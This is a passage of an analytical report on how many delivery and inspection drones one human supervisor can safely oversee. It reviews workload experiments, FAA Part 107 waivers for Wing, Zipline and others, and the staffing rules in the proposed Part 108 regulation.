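| Workload measured by the sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own ratings, rescaled | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The model had predicted overload in every condition, but the sensors recorded none. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the predictions and measurements evidently use different units. Predictions for the double encounter reached 119, while the measured scale stops at 100. Growth in workload is easier to compare. Between 29 and 76 aircraft, the formula gives an 18% rise, but measured workload hardly changed.

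The pilots did worst at noticing changes in the weather. In the first session, four of the six had still not noticed or acted on a new weather report more than two minutes after it appeared, and three were still marked wrong on a question more than five minutes after. The fleets were smaller in that session, and the researchers had told most of the pilots roughly when to expect a new report. The pilots did better in the second session, with more than twice as many drones, and Adams and colleagues attributed the improvement to learning. The new weather appeared as a changed line of text on a slide, so the number of drones had little effect on whether the pilots noticed it. At Docklands, too, the crew missed a figure on a screen that gave no alert.

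### Whether it debunks the older theory

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse. They say researchers developed that theory for ground robots in the early 2010s, before drones were highly autonomous. The results count against any rule that treats every extra drone as an equal extra burden, but not against fan-out or event load, because both predict what the experiment found.

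No individual drone needed the pilots' help in these simulations. Software assigned the orders and flew the deliveries, and the team left out the command to land a drone immediately, which pilots rarely use. The pilots supervised an area of airspace, which was the same size in both sessions. In each hour they had to deal with three crewed aircraft and one change of weather, however many drones were flying. Even if each of these took five minutes of undivided attention, U would be 0.33 with either 30 or 90 drones. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this, since with the larger fleet about 54% of the pilots' fixations (the moments when the eyes rest on one spot) were on the crewed-aircraft display and only 19% were on the map of the drones.

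A fair test would also have varied the order of the sessions. The larger fleet always came second, when the pilots already knew the task, and practice visibly lowered their workload. In the first session, measured workload fell between the first and third ordinary periods by 6 points for the group with 10 nests and by 10 for the group with 24. A drop of that size could easily hide a rise caused by the extra drones. In the last ordinary period of each session, when the pilots had settled in, the score was 27.7 with the larger fleet and about 25 with the smaller ones. That difference is well within the spread of the data, but it is in the direction expected if extra drones add to workload.

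Six pilots are too few to show that an effect is absent. Suppose the change in workload between the two sessions had a standard deviation of 5 points across pilots (an invented but modest figure). The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 5 points either side of the average change. The 18% rise in the logarithmic model is also about 5 points on the measured scale, so researchers could hardly distinguish it from no change with an experiment of this size. To show that fleet size makes no practical difference, they would have to choose the largest increase they would ignore and show that the whole interval lies below it.

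The report's summary mentions no significant differences in overall workload, but the detailed analysis of the double encounter shows a small, significant increase with more drones, mostly in the later minutes.

The high scores for situation awareness may also overstate how aware the pilots were. Two of the three questions in each block asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or operability soon, and the right answer was nearly always "no". A pilot who always answered "no" without looking at the screen would have got at least 10 of those 12 questions right. In ordinary periods, any crewed aircraft on the display counted as a correct answer to the third question.

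Steady workload does not guarantee steady performance either. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports experiments in which people became less accurate after large increases in the number of drones, although their workload hardly differed from the baseline. After smaller increases, workload stayed level or fell. An operator who tracks only supervisors' workload could miss the point at which they start making mistakes.

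Wing provided the pilots, interface, simulator and room, and stands to gain if regulators stop basing rules on the number of drones per pilot. Funding came through the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit research body, and the report acknowledges NASA. An FAA (2021) briefing mentions an earlier non-disclosure agreement between the university and Wing. These ties don't show bias, and testing Wing's pilots on its system required the company's help. But the team began with the hypothesis that fleet size would make no difference, and a small sample favours that hypothesis by making any difference harder to detect. A replication by a group without ties to a drone company would be very useful.

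Even allowing for these objections, the workload was low. If practice hid a rise of ten points, the true score with the larger fleet would be about 39, still far below the overload threshold of 60. If the scoring algorithm is sound, an experienced pilot can watch 76 normally working delivery drones for an hour without being overloaded. It is unknown how the same pilot would cope if three of the 76 were failing, or in the seventh hour of a shift.

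The team planned a second phase to vary factors it expected to matter, including the size of the area and the density of drones in it. The results do not appear to have been published. At the meeting in July 2025, nearly a year after the first report, Adams was still presenting Phase I.

### Experiments with more demanding work

Before the Wing experiment, two of its researchers, Julie Adams and Christopher Sanchez, worked on a broader project, A26, for ASSURE, the FAA's university research alliance on drones. The project's report, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), reviewed about 100 papers on people supervising several vehicles. The studies involved two to twenty vehicles, mostly in simulations without realistic flight dynamics, and few participants had a piloting background. The studies relied heavily on participants' own ratings, and very few measured safety directly,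 for example by counting collisions or airspace violations. None had used real aircraft on missions like those operators now plan.

The project then worked out two jobs. In the first, a supervisor in an office oversees up to 100 identical drones, each making a separate delivery. In the second, a supervisor in rough terrain oversees up to 11 aircraft of different kinds that must work together to set controlled fires along a ridge. For the delivery job alone, the team described 38 unexpected events and ten distractions. ASSURE had planned to test people on such tasks, but in 2021 it dropped the tests and expanded the computer modelling instead. A26 is therefore a good catalogue of what might go wrong, but its findings about people's limits come from computer models rather than tests.

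NASA has tested how people handle an event that affects many aircraft at once. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022), blocks of airspace closed without warning, and pilots had to reroute several delivery drones simultaneously. In some runs the pilots worked out the routes themselves, and in others software helped. With the software, they responded faster, found more efficient routes and reported significantly less workload. They nearly always avoided the closed airspace, with or without the software.

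Pilots succeeded nearly 100% of the time in both conditions, so the task was too easy to reveal a limit. The automation shortened each event, the third term in the event-load formula, but the time saved would have affected success rates only with more aircraft or a tighter deadline. The absolute times are also unreliable. Because of the pandemic, the pilots worked from home and told a researcher which controls to operate, which presumably slowed every command.

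*Drones for disaster response*, an October 2025 article from Oregon State University, describes a wildfire simulation in which certified pilots supervised large uncrewed aircraft that drop water or fire retardant. The simulation had only four aircraft, but each required far more work. The "air boss", who coordinates all the aircraft at the fire, gave instructions by radio for one aircraft at a time. The pilot had to select that aircraft, send the command and confirm by voice, while listening to crewed aircraft and keeping the uncrewed ones clear of them. The pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two arrived at once from distant places.

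*FleetScape* comes closest to testing fan-out, because the drones needed frequent help. Xu and colleagues gave six experienced pilots a headset that showed the drones moving around five buildings in a three-dimensional miniature city. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute runs. The order varied between pilots, a control that the Wing experiment lacked. The researchers paused each run three times to ask the pilots what was happening.

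| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event load U, from the times above | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots lost track of individual drones when supervising between 5 and 10, below the calculated limit of 10.6. This fits the queueing formula, in which waits grow long well before U reaches 1. Xu and colleagues therefore consider 5 to 10 the practical range. One licensed pilot said five would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

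The drop in output per drone is weaker evidence, because 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points and may have been running out of points to inspect. The sample was also only six pilots, as at Wing, and individual scores varied widely. The direction of the awareness result is believable, but the exact figures are unreliable.

The event load with 15 drones should have been impossible to handle, but the pilots coped by changing how they worked. They improved routes by hand when they had five drones, but with 15, several of them left the routes to the software and stepped in only when it got stuck. Planning new routes accounts for just over half of the attention in the fan-out calculation, and removing it raises the fan-out from 10.6 to about 22. Supervisors can drop optional work when they are busy, so a single fan-out figure depends as much on how a person works as on their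 capacity. However, dropping this work meant that the pilots knew less about each drone and would presumably have been slower to recognise a fault that the software did not report.

### What sets the limit

| Experiment | Aircraft | What the supervisor had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | About 30, then 76 | Watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather; pause the fleet | Normal workload; several pilots late to notice the weather |
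| Sadler and colleagues | Several at once | Reroute drones around closed airspace | Nearly always successful; less workload with automation |
| Oregon State University | 4 | Command each aircraft, answer the radio, avoid traffic | Successful, but worse when other aircraft came close |
| Xu and colleagues | 5, 10 and 15 | Relaunch, reroute or steer individual drones | Less aware of individual drones from 10 upwards |

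Supervisors in one experiment had more trouble with four aircraft than supervisors in another had with 76 drones. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the pattern fits the event-load model. A single command covered all 76 drones, while the supervisors of four aircraft had to handle each one separately. An operator who wants each person to supervise more aircraft has more to gain from removing work that grows with the fleet than from finding exceptional supervisors.

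Radio work can limit how many aircraft one person can supervise. Aptima reports that Adams compared three uses of drones at the meeting and concluded that communication requirements explained the changes in workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. If each of four aircraft required 30 radio exchanges an hour, each lasting 20 seconds, the exchanges would take up 40 minutes of the hour. A spoken instruction cannot wait the way a drone holding over a field can, and a supervisor who is busy with something else may miss it. This problem is greatest for large aircraft that fly under air traffic control.

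The distance between aircraft also matters. In the first session of the Wing experiment, the two crewed aircraft in the double encounter were close together and the pilots could watch both at once. Their eyes came to rest 11% less often than during the single encounter. In the second session the two aircraft were far apart, and the pilots' eyes came to rest 18% more often than during the single encounter. The wildfire pilots also struggled most with two intruders from distant places. Fifty drones over one suburb may therefore be easier to supervise than 20 spread across three cities, each with its own weather and helicopters.

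There is probably a lower limit too. The Wing pilots averaged 18.4 on the rescaled ratings when supervising 76 drones, which the team classes as underload. Several regulators at the July meeting argued that people who oversee highly automated aircraft need regular tasks to stay aware of the situation. A supervisor with too little to do may be slow to notice a changed line of weather text, and a smaller fleet would make that worse.

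Reducing the number of aircraft per supervisor also does little to help when something affects every aircraft at once. If a storm means each drone needs two minutes of attention, cutting the ratio from 100 drones per supervisor to 50 reduces the work from 200 minutes to 100, but most of the batteries will still run out before the supervisor reaches those drones. A tested command that lands all the drones safely solves the problem at either ratio.

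## How operators staff flights of several aircraft under US waivers

Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), bars anyone from controlling more than one drone at the same time, or acting as remote pilot or visual observer for more than one. The ban is in section 107.35, which was still in the government's online text, eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), in June 2026. It applies even if the drones are automated, according to FAA guidance that Rupprecht Law, a US law firm, quotes on its website. A company that wants one person to supervise several aircraft under Part 107 therefore needs a waiver.

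Under the rule on observers, two pilots who share an observer while both their drones are in the air need a waiver, even though each pilot flies only one. The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*, a guide to how FAA evaluators judge applications, gives this example.

### What an applicant has to show

The FAA can waive section 107.35 if it finds that the flights will be safe under the waiver's terms. It cannot waive section 107.19, which makes the remote pilot directly responsible for the operation and requires the pilot to be able to direct the aircraft. A pilot with 100 drones therefore has the same legal duty for each one as a pilot who flies a single drone.

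The FAA's *Waiver Application Instructions* require the company to identify the risks and propose ways to reduce them, in a form field that holds 15,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 words. *Textual and Network Analysis of Part 107 Waivers*, by Paradis, Jordan and colleagues, counted 141 waivers of the one-aircraft rule and 273 of the rule that the pilot must be able to see the drone, though one certificate can waive both.

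According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023), applicants should explain how the pilot will find out that one aircraft has failed, respond if several fail together, and safely stop all of them. These are good questions because a manageable average workload doesn't show whether the pilot can handle such events. But an applicant can answer them all without saying how often an aircraft needs attention or for how long, and the FAA's guidance sets no maximum number of aircraft.

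Evaluators do not examine the software either, unless the aircraft is going through type certification, the FAA's approval of a design. According to the FAA, they look mainly at where the drones will fly and what a falling one could hit. The operator can close the area to outsiders, use drones too light to hurt anyone, or leave a buffer zone at least as wide as the drones' height above the ground, so that a drone at 400 feet (122 metres) stays at least 400 feet from the nearest outsider. The FAA tells its evaluators to widen the zone for fast or gliding aircraft. A drone that loses power at 400 feet while flying at 30 metres per second would fall for about five seconds and travel about 150 metres, ignoring air resistance, which would take it past the edge of a 122-metre buffer.

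A waiver may allow a large number of aircraft per person only because a crash in that area would do little harm, so the number is weak evidence that one person can look after that many aircraft.

### The Wing and Zipline waivers

Wing's largest permission is the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) that took effect in September 2025. It came just after an FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) that lasted only for the summer. An earlier FAA *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2024) covers high-speed flights. Zipline has one FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for two sites in California and another FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for its delivery operations.

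| Waiver | Most aircraft per pilot | Pilot's location | Lowest visibility | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, September 2025 to September 2029 | 100 | Anywhere in the continental US | 0.8 km; zero at test sites | Observers; no hovering over outsiders |
| Wing, May to August 2025 | 50 | Not specified | Ordinary limit, 4.8 km | Closed areas; crew as in the application |
| Wing, December 2024 to December 2028 | 5 | On site | Ordinary limit, 4.8 km | Observers; closed areas; daylight; up to 240 km/h |
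| Zipline in California, November 2025 to July 2027 | 10 | On site | 1.6 km | Observers; closed areas |
| Zipline delivery operations, January 2025 to September 2028 | 6 | Not specified | 3.2 km | Line-of-sight rule still applies; one operating area per pilot; parachutes |

Since September 2025, Wing has held both a permission for 5 aircraft and one for 100. The human capacity for attention is the same under both permissions, but the flights differ. At 240 kilometres per hour, a drone covers about 840 metres in the 12.5 seconds that pilots in the US Navy study took, on average, to react. The certificates do not give the FAA's reasons for either number, or for the increase from 50 to 100 within a few months, so they do not show whether new safety data played a part.

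The 100-aircraft waiver does not cover Wing's ordinary deliveries. Under it, the FAA forbids Wing to carry other people's property for payment beyond the pilot's sight, because Part 107 does not let the agency waive the line-of-sight rule for that purpose. Zipline's California waiver bans paid carriage on every flight. Companies that deliver for payment over longer distances instead use an air carrier certificate under Part 135, together with exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* describes such an exemption for flights without observers in Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas. AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom* reports a similar one for Wing.

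The phrase "One pilot, 100 drones" therefore doesn't show how many customers' orders one Wing pilot supervises. When Wing applied for type certification of its Hummingbird delivery drone, it planned for up to 20 aircraft per pilot, according to a notice on govinfo, the US government's document archive. That figure was also a planned maximum, so it doesn't show how Wing normally staffs its flights.

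#### Weather

Wing's pilots may fly customer-type routes in visibility as low as half a mile (0.8 kilometres), but never in cloud. At Wing's test sites, the FAA allows flights in cloud and zero visibility. These limits are hard to reconcile with the rule that observers must be able to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone. If each observer can see only half a mile, covering that area around one drone takes at least 16 observers, and in thick fog observers cannot cover it at all. Wing's application may resolve the conflict, but under the published terms the observer rule will often prevent flights that the visibility limit allows.

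For Wing, the FAA accepts a visibility observation from either the control station or the place where the drone is ready to fly. Read literally, this rule would let a pilot in California approve a flight in Texas based on the visibility in California. Zipline's California waiver prevents this by also requiring a mile of visibility wherever the drone flies.

#### Training

All five waivers list the same eight training subjects: the aircraft's limitations, its programming, normal procedures, abnormal procedures, avoiding other aircraft, teamwork, flight training, and a demonstration of ground and flying skills. The company has to document the training, but the published conditions set no minimum hours or refresher date.

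Oddly, the waiver conditions also require training flights to follow the ordinary Part 107 rules, which allow one aircraft per person. A new pilot can therefore practise with only one real drone at a time, and has to learn to supervise several in a simulator or during live operations. This makes the quality of the simulator very important, but the published conditions do not mention one.

#### Displays and alerts

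The control station must show each drone's altitude, position, direction, speed, battery condition, link strength and distance from the station. Most of the waivers also require it to show the status of satellite positioning. The station must alert the pilot when a drone's performance degrades, its link fails, it leaves its permitted area or something intrudes on that area.

The list does not include wind, so a Wing pilot's control station could meet these published conditions without a wind reading. The Docklands crew had one and missed it. The alerts may be given "audibly and/or visually", so a silent symbol is enough. That is a low standard for a person watching 100 aircraft, although a company can promise more in its application.

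#### What the pilot must be able to do

The pilot has to keep the aircraft inside the permitted area, give way to other aircraft and stop the operation when necessary. The drones fly their routes automatically, with manual flight as a fallback. The control station must have automatic emergency actions ready, such as holding position, descending or returning. Under the waivers for 10, 50 and 100 aircraft, each drone needs an independent system that can bring it down inside the area if its normal controls fail, and one drone's failure must not endanger the others.

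Pilots could not perform many of these duties by hand. For example, the flight termination and geofencing systems need a check before every flight, which means one check every 12 seconds if 100 drones each make three flights an hour. Software has to do the checking, and the pilot must make sure that any drone that fails stays on the ground.

Wing must stop flying as soon as it safely can if people or property are in danger, if it breaks any condition of its waiver, or if a pilot and an observer lose two-way contact. The FAA also requires Zipline to stop its California flights if an outside aircraft enters the area or if satellite positioning is lost or degraded, which leaves less to the pilot's judgment. These extra rules suit Zipline's two closed sites, but a company with ten delivery areas could hardly stop work every time a helicopter passed through one of them.

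The FAA may cancel any of these waivers at any time, and any breach is grounds for cancellation. A company cannot transfer its waiver, and it needs specific FAA approval to combine waivers to fly a larger number of aircraft. Zipline also needs an amendment or a new waiver to switch to another drone model.

### What a headline ratio leaves out

In 2023, Matternet obtained a waiver for one pilot to supervise 20 delivery drones at a single test site, with a visual observer. Sunflower Labs, whose security drones patrol private property from docks, has a waiver for six drones per pilot. Matternet had no customers to serve at the test site, whereas a security drone may have to investigate an unexpected alarm, so the limits don't show which company has better pilots or more reliable software.

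*UAS “Advanced Operations” Exemptions* (2024), by the crop-dusting pilots' trade association NAAA, describes an FAA exemption for farm drones that was first granted to the manufacturer Hylio. The exemption lets one operator fly three drones at once, at night and without observers, as long as the pilot in command can see them. Flying three drones in view of one person may take fewer staff in total than flying 20 with a team of observers.

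An FAA example for applicants shows how large that team can get. The FAA assumes that an observer spots an approaching aircraft at 1.5 statute miles (2.4 kilometres). Spotting it, telling the pilot, deciding what to do and landing the drone take 30 seconds, in which the other aircraft covers one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres). The FAA subtracts one from 1.5 and concludes that the drone may fly up to half a nautical mile (about 930 metres) from the observer. But the first figure is in statute miles and the second is in nautical miles, so the correct distance is about 560 metres.

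At 560 metres, an observer covers about one square kilometre instead of 2.7. On these assumptions, a delivery area of 20 square kilometres needs at least 20 observers. Even if one pilot were in charge of 100 drones there, the company would need at least 21 people, including the pilot, or about one for every five aircraft.

The waivers count software upgrades as maintenance, and after any maintenance each aircraft needs a test flight under the ordinary rules, with one pilot per drone. Updating 100 drones therefore requires 100 separate flights, which at five minutes each take more than eight hours of pilot time. The test flights are a sensible precaution after what happened to Amazon's drones at Pendleton, but ratios of aircraft to pilots don't include the time they take.

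#### In the air, on a dock, on the map

Companies can count their aircraft in several ways, and the results may differ by a factor of 20 or more. Suppose one supervisor covers 40 substations, each with one drone on a dock, and each drone flies a single 20-minute patrol at a random time in an eight-hour shift. The company can truthfully advertise one person for 40 sites or 40 drones, but on average only 1.7 drones are in the air at once.

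More than four would be in the air together only about 2.5% of the time, and software could hold the fifth on its dock. A waiver for four aircraft would therefore be enough for this company, although it might seem to need one for ten times as many. The calculation fails if something triggers many flights at once, such as a storm that leaves every substation needing an inspection.

Delivery drones fly most at dinner time, when many customers order at once, so the average for the day understates the supervisor's load at that hour. A useful account of the ratio of drones to supervisors would include the highest number in flight at once, the number of separate places they fly over, and the number of people on the ground who help watch them.

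### Who watches and who is on site

#### Delivery companies

UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, described its staffing in unusual detail when it asked to move its pilots to a control room in Kentucky. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) reproduces this account, which is the company's own description of its plans at the time. The company's staffing may have changed since.

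The pilots would supervise Matternet drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio, starting with one aircraft each. For one example route, the move would not have saved any labour:

| Arrangement | Pilot | People on site | Total for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at the route | 1 | 2 observers | 3 |
| Pilot in Kentucky, observers watch the sky | 1 | 3 observers | 4 |
| Pilot in Kentucky, radar watches the sky | 1 | 2 ground crew, depending on the route | 3 |

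The departing pilot had also inspected the aircraft and watched one end of the route. Radar replaced the watching, but someone still had to inspect the aircraft. Savings would come only later, if each pilot took on more aircraft.

In the radar version, the pilot's display changes colour as another aircraft approaches. Blue means the radar has detected the aircraft, and white means it is heading towards the alert zone. Yellow is accompanied by a spoken "caution", and the pilot may act. Red is accompanied by a spoken "warning", and the pilot must act, because the software predicts that the two aircraft will pass within both 250 feet vertically and 2,000 feet horizontally (76 and 610 metres). The pilot has four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency landing. A control-room supervisor may oversee several pilots and help when one of them is busy.

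In the Oregon State University experiment, Wing's pilots instead supervised the fleet as a whole. The 100-aircraft waiver seems to be based on the same division of labour, as it requires a single integrated system to control and monitor the drones. However the pilots are organised, ground crews still do some of the work, such as the daily obstacle scans by Amazon's crews in Arizona.

#### Docks and police drones

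The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for Flying Lion, a Californian drone operator, allows each pilot to fly up to four dock-based drones at once from June 2026. The pilot may be anywhere in the continental US or its territories. Except within two miles of an airport, observers are optional if the drones stay low and, in most cases, near buildings or other obstacles that crewed aircraft avoid. Crewed aircraft do fly low near some structures, so a receiver for their position broadcasts must also be running. The dock must be lit well enough to show whether the drone is fit to fly, presumably so that the pilot can inspect it by camera.

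Each of Flying Lion's drones has its own controller, which the company must label and keep within the pilot's easy reach. The labels guard against sending a command to the wrong drone, which becomes more likely with each added controller. All the aircraft must also be within 180 degrees of the pilot's forward view. This condition makes sense for a pilot in a field, but it can only sensibly refer to the screens when the pilot is in another state. One pilot could not fly 100 aircraft this way, whatever the software could do, because the controllers would not all fit within easy reach.

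The FAA also requires Flying Lion's drones to fly to set points before operations and hold there until someone confirms by eye that they are in the right place. Wing's summer 2025 waiver had the same condition. This check is an easy way to catch the kind of error that moved the Orlando light show towards its audience.

A pilot has more to do when a police drone responds to an emergency call. The aircraft can fly to the address by itself, but the pilot then has to point the camera, follow anyone who runs and tell officers what is behind a fence. If this takes the pilot's full attention, the pilot can in practice handle only one drone at an incident, even if the force has docks on ten roofs. A second drone could fly home automatically in the meantime if someone else watches for other aircraft.

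#### Where the operators differ

All these arrangements have at least a named pilot who can stop the flights, an automatic response when the link fails, and a way of watching the sky other than the pilot's own eyes. The companies disagree mainly over how closely the pilot should follow each drone. In UPS's plan, the pilot was to make the avoidance manoeuvre for a specific drone, which justified starting at 1:1. Wing's pilots mostly leave individual drones to the software.

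Wing's approach is more promising for routine deliveries because it removes most of the work that grows with the fleet. It also depends more on software that the FAA does not evaluate when it grants a waiver. Records of pilots' interventions would show whether 100 aircraft is too many or needlessly few. Part 107 requires a report after a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property, but none of the five Wing and Zipline waivers requires the company to report interventions.

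## The proposed US rule for routine flights beyond sight

In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace most of these waivers and exemptions with a single set of rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. They would become Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations. On 3 December 2026, according to AVweb, the White House was still reviewing the final text, four days before the legal deadline. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for more public comments, supplies some of the earlier dates:

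| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The FAA misses the deadline Congress had set for a proposal |
| 7 August 2025 | The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) publish the proposal |
| 6 October 2025 | The comment period closes, with about 3,100 comments |
| 28 January to 11 February 2026 | The FAA takes further comments on right of way and position broadcasts |
| 1 February 2026 | The deadline in a presidential order passes |
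| 10 July 2026 | The White House review begins |
| 7 December 2026 | The legal deadline for the final rule |

The FAA refused a request in early 2026 for more than two weeks to comment because an extension could delay the rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*.

The final rule will probably resemble the proposal. In July 2026, FedScoop reported, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that the version already public was "very much what's coming". He also said that the transportation secretary had held the rule back to avoid tying the agency to particular technology. The parts about equipment are therefore the most likely to change, and the parts about people the least likely.

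### From the pilot to the company

Under Part 107, the remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight, even when working for a large company. The trade site DRONELIFE (2025) reports that waivers for company-wide operations had to be in one person's name, which made that person liable. Under Part 108, the company would apply for permission and be responsible for the flights. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this a "corporate responsibility model".

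In its proposal, quoted by the news site DroneXL (2025), the FAA argues that the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking as aircraft become more autonomous. The industry relies on technology to keep flights safe, partly because nobody on board can do it. This is a fair description of drone delivery. But a pilot who does less may still be the right person to hold responsible, so the case for holding the company responsible also depends on whether it controls whatever replaced the pilot. A delivery company usually does, because it chooses the software, the routes, the wind limits and the number of staff.

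The change means little for a self-employed bridge inspector, who is both the pilot and the company. Nilsson, an aviation lawyer, notes in a white paper that operating certificate holders who do every job themselves would be exempt from several of the safety management duties (Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*).

### The operations supervisor and the flight coordinator

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs that the proposal would create. The operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, for keeping flights within the rules and the aircraft's limits, and for ensuring that staff are properly trained. The flight coordinator supervises the aircraft directly and intervenes if necessary. Despite the title, the operations supervisor is closer to a manager and may never look at a live flight.

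Neither of them would need a pilot certificate. The company would train them in subjects such as speed and altitude limits, equipment, controlled airspace and flying over people, and only those whom the company, rather than the government, had judged qualified could direct a flight. TSA could check them against watchlists and take their fingerprints.

It is less clear when a company needs a flight coordinator. In its fact sheet, the FAA proposes to require both an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator, under a heading about "certified operators". But the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that companies must designate a supervisor and, "as needed", flight coordinators. The section numbers that Nilsson gives place the staffing rules before the separate parts on permits and certificates, which suggests that the rules apply to companies with either kind of permission.

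What "as needed" means probably depends on the aircraft. Manufacturers would have to set operational limitations for each design, and these would be the natural place to specify whether a person must be available during flight. An aircraft that sends ambiguous pictures of the drop point to a person needs a coordinator, but one that instead abandons the delivery and flies home may not.

If that reading is right, whether anyone watches the flight could depend on the manufacturer's paperwork. Manufacturers would have a commercial reason to leave the coordinator out, since an aircraft that needs no staff in flight is cheaper to run. As a safeguard, a manufacturer should have to flight-test its aircraft with nobody watching, through lost links, blocked landing spots and late encounters with other aircraft, before it could claim that no coordinator is needed.

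### How many aircraft each coordinator may oversee

The proposal sets no fixed ratio of aircraft to coordinators. Nilsson reports that a company may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions, under standards that the FAA approves. The FAA would evaluate, case by case, proposals to fly several drones at once.

*The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, in the trade publication Autonomy Global, reads the draft differently. It argues that one supervisor could oversee a fleet in some cases, such as after a validation check, but only one drone at a time under more restrictive permits. This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's summary. DLA Piper's list includes a one-aircraft limit only for recreational flying, and that limit applies to the operator.

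Including emergencies makes this a much stricter test than one based on average workload. Suppose a storm means that every drone needs two minutes of a coordinator's attention, and each can safely hover for ten minutes. The sixth drone would wait ten minutes and the seventh twelve, so one coordinator can safely oversee six. Under a strict reading of the rule, a company that wanted to give each coordinator 20 or 100 drones would therefore first have to prove that one command can land the whole fleet safely.

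If the rule is read loosely, the FAA could approve any number the company proposes, and the numbers approved case by case in Wing's waivers already vary widely. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticizes the FAA for often calling operations "scalable" without defining the word. It could mean more drones per company or more drones per person, and only the second makes supervision harder. Companies could resolve this ambiguity by stating each coordinator's event load and the longest safe wait in their applications.

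### Permits and certificates

A company would fly under either an operating permit or an operating certificate. Permits would be for lower-risk flights, and the FAA expects to issue them quickly. They would limit aircraft weight, fleet size and the number of people below. The FAA sorts areas by population into five categories, from nearly empty land (Category 1) to the centres of major cities (Category 5).

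| Permit | Most active aircraft | Heaviest aircraft | Densest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 25 kg | Category 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 50 kg | Category 3 |
| Civic interest, such as police work, under a government contract | 25 | 50 kg | Category 3 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 50 kg | Category 2 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 600 kg | Category 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 25 kg | Category 3 |

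These figures come from DLA Piper. Another law firm, Pillsbury, agrees on package delivery but gives 25 aircraft for agriculture.

The permit's limit of 100 active delivery drones applies to the whole company, however many coordinators it employs, while the 100 in Wing's waiver applies to one pilot. The limit's effect also depends on what counts as "active". If drones charging on their docks count, a company with 150 drones needs a certificate even if it never flies more than 40 at once.

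To get a certificate, a company would go through a longer FAA review, with validation tests, risk assessments and an approved training programme. It would also need a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, fixing them and checking that the fixes work. For example, a company could use this process to identify and correct late responses by its coordinators on windy evenings.

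Permit holders would not need such a system. If the FAA accepted the ratio, a company with 99 light drones over a suburb could assign them all to one coordinator and lack the process most likely to reveal that the coordinator is overloaded. The thresholds reflect how much harm a crash could do, which the FAA's evaluators also assess for waivers, but hardly reflect how difficult the fleet is to supervise. A better threshold would also count the drones per coordinator.

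Nilsson expects the FAA to set a transition period, after which holders of existing waivers would have to comply with Part 108. Some of their current operations may not be allowed under the proposed rule. For example, Wing has a waiver for flights at up to 240 kilometres per hour, but the proposed speed limit is 87 knots, or about 160 kilometres per hour.

### What the design would do in place of the pilot

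A Part 107 pilot can sometimes make up for a mediocre aircraft by noticing a strange vibration or landing before the wind gets too strong. Part 108 would have manufacturers and companies prepare for these problems before the flight:

| What a pilot's skill used to cover | What would cover it under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Controlling the aircraft in gusts or after a fault | Tests of the structure, hardware and software |
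| Knowing what the aircraft cannot do | Limits that the manufacturer sets |
| Spotting other aircraft | Detect-and-avoid equipment and automated data services |
| Reacting to a lost link | Checks of radio coverage and a contingency procedure for each approved area |
| Judging whether the aircraft is fit to fly | The manufacturer's maintenance instructions and a ban on flying with a known or suspected defect |
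| Noticing interference | Protection against electronic interference and hacking |

Manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry standards the FAA has accepted, then submit a declaration of compliance. This is much quicker than type certification and suits drones better because their designs change often. However, safety depends heavily on how demanding the standards are and how honestly manufacturers apply them.

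The Coventry crash followed a software change that the manufacturer had not fully retested. Under Part 108, manufacturers would keep records of their tests and of each aircraft's exact configuration, so an investigator could find such a mistake after a crash. Preventing such a crash would take a standard that requires manufacturers to repeat the relevant tests after every change.

The FAA would approve automated data service providers, which could keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. A drone company could hire a provider or act as its own. If a hired provider's software sent two drones through the same block of airspace, the drone company would still be responsible for its flight, although it could not have inspected the code and its coordinator would know even less about what had gone wrong.

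#### What a person may do in flight

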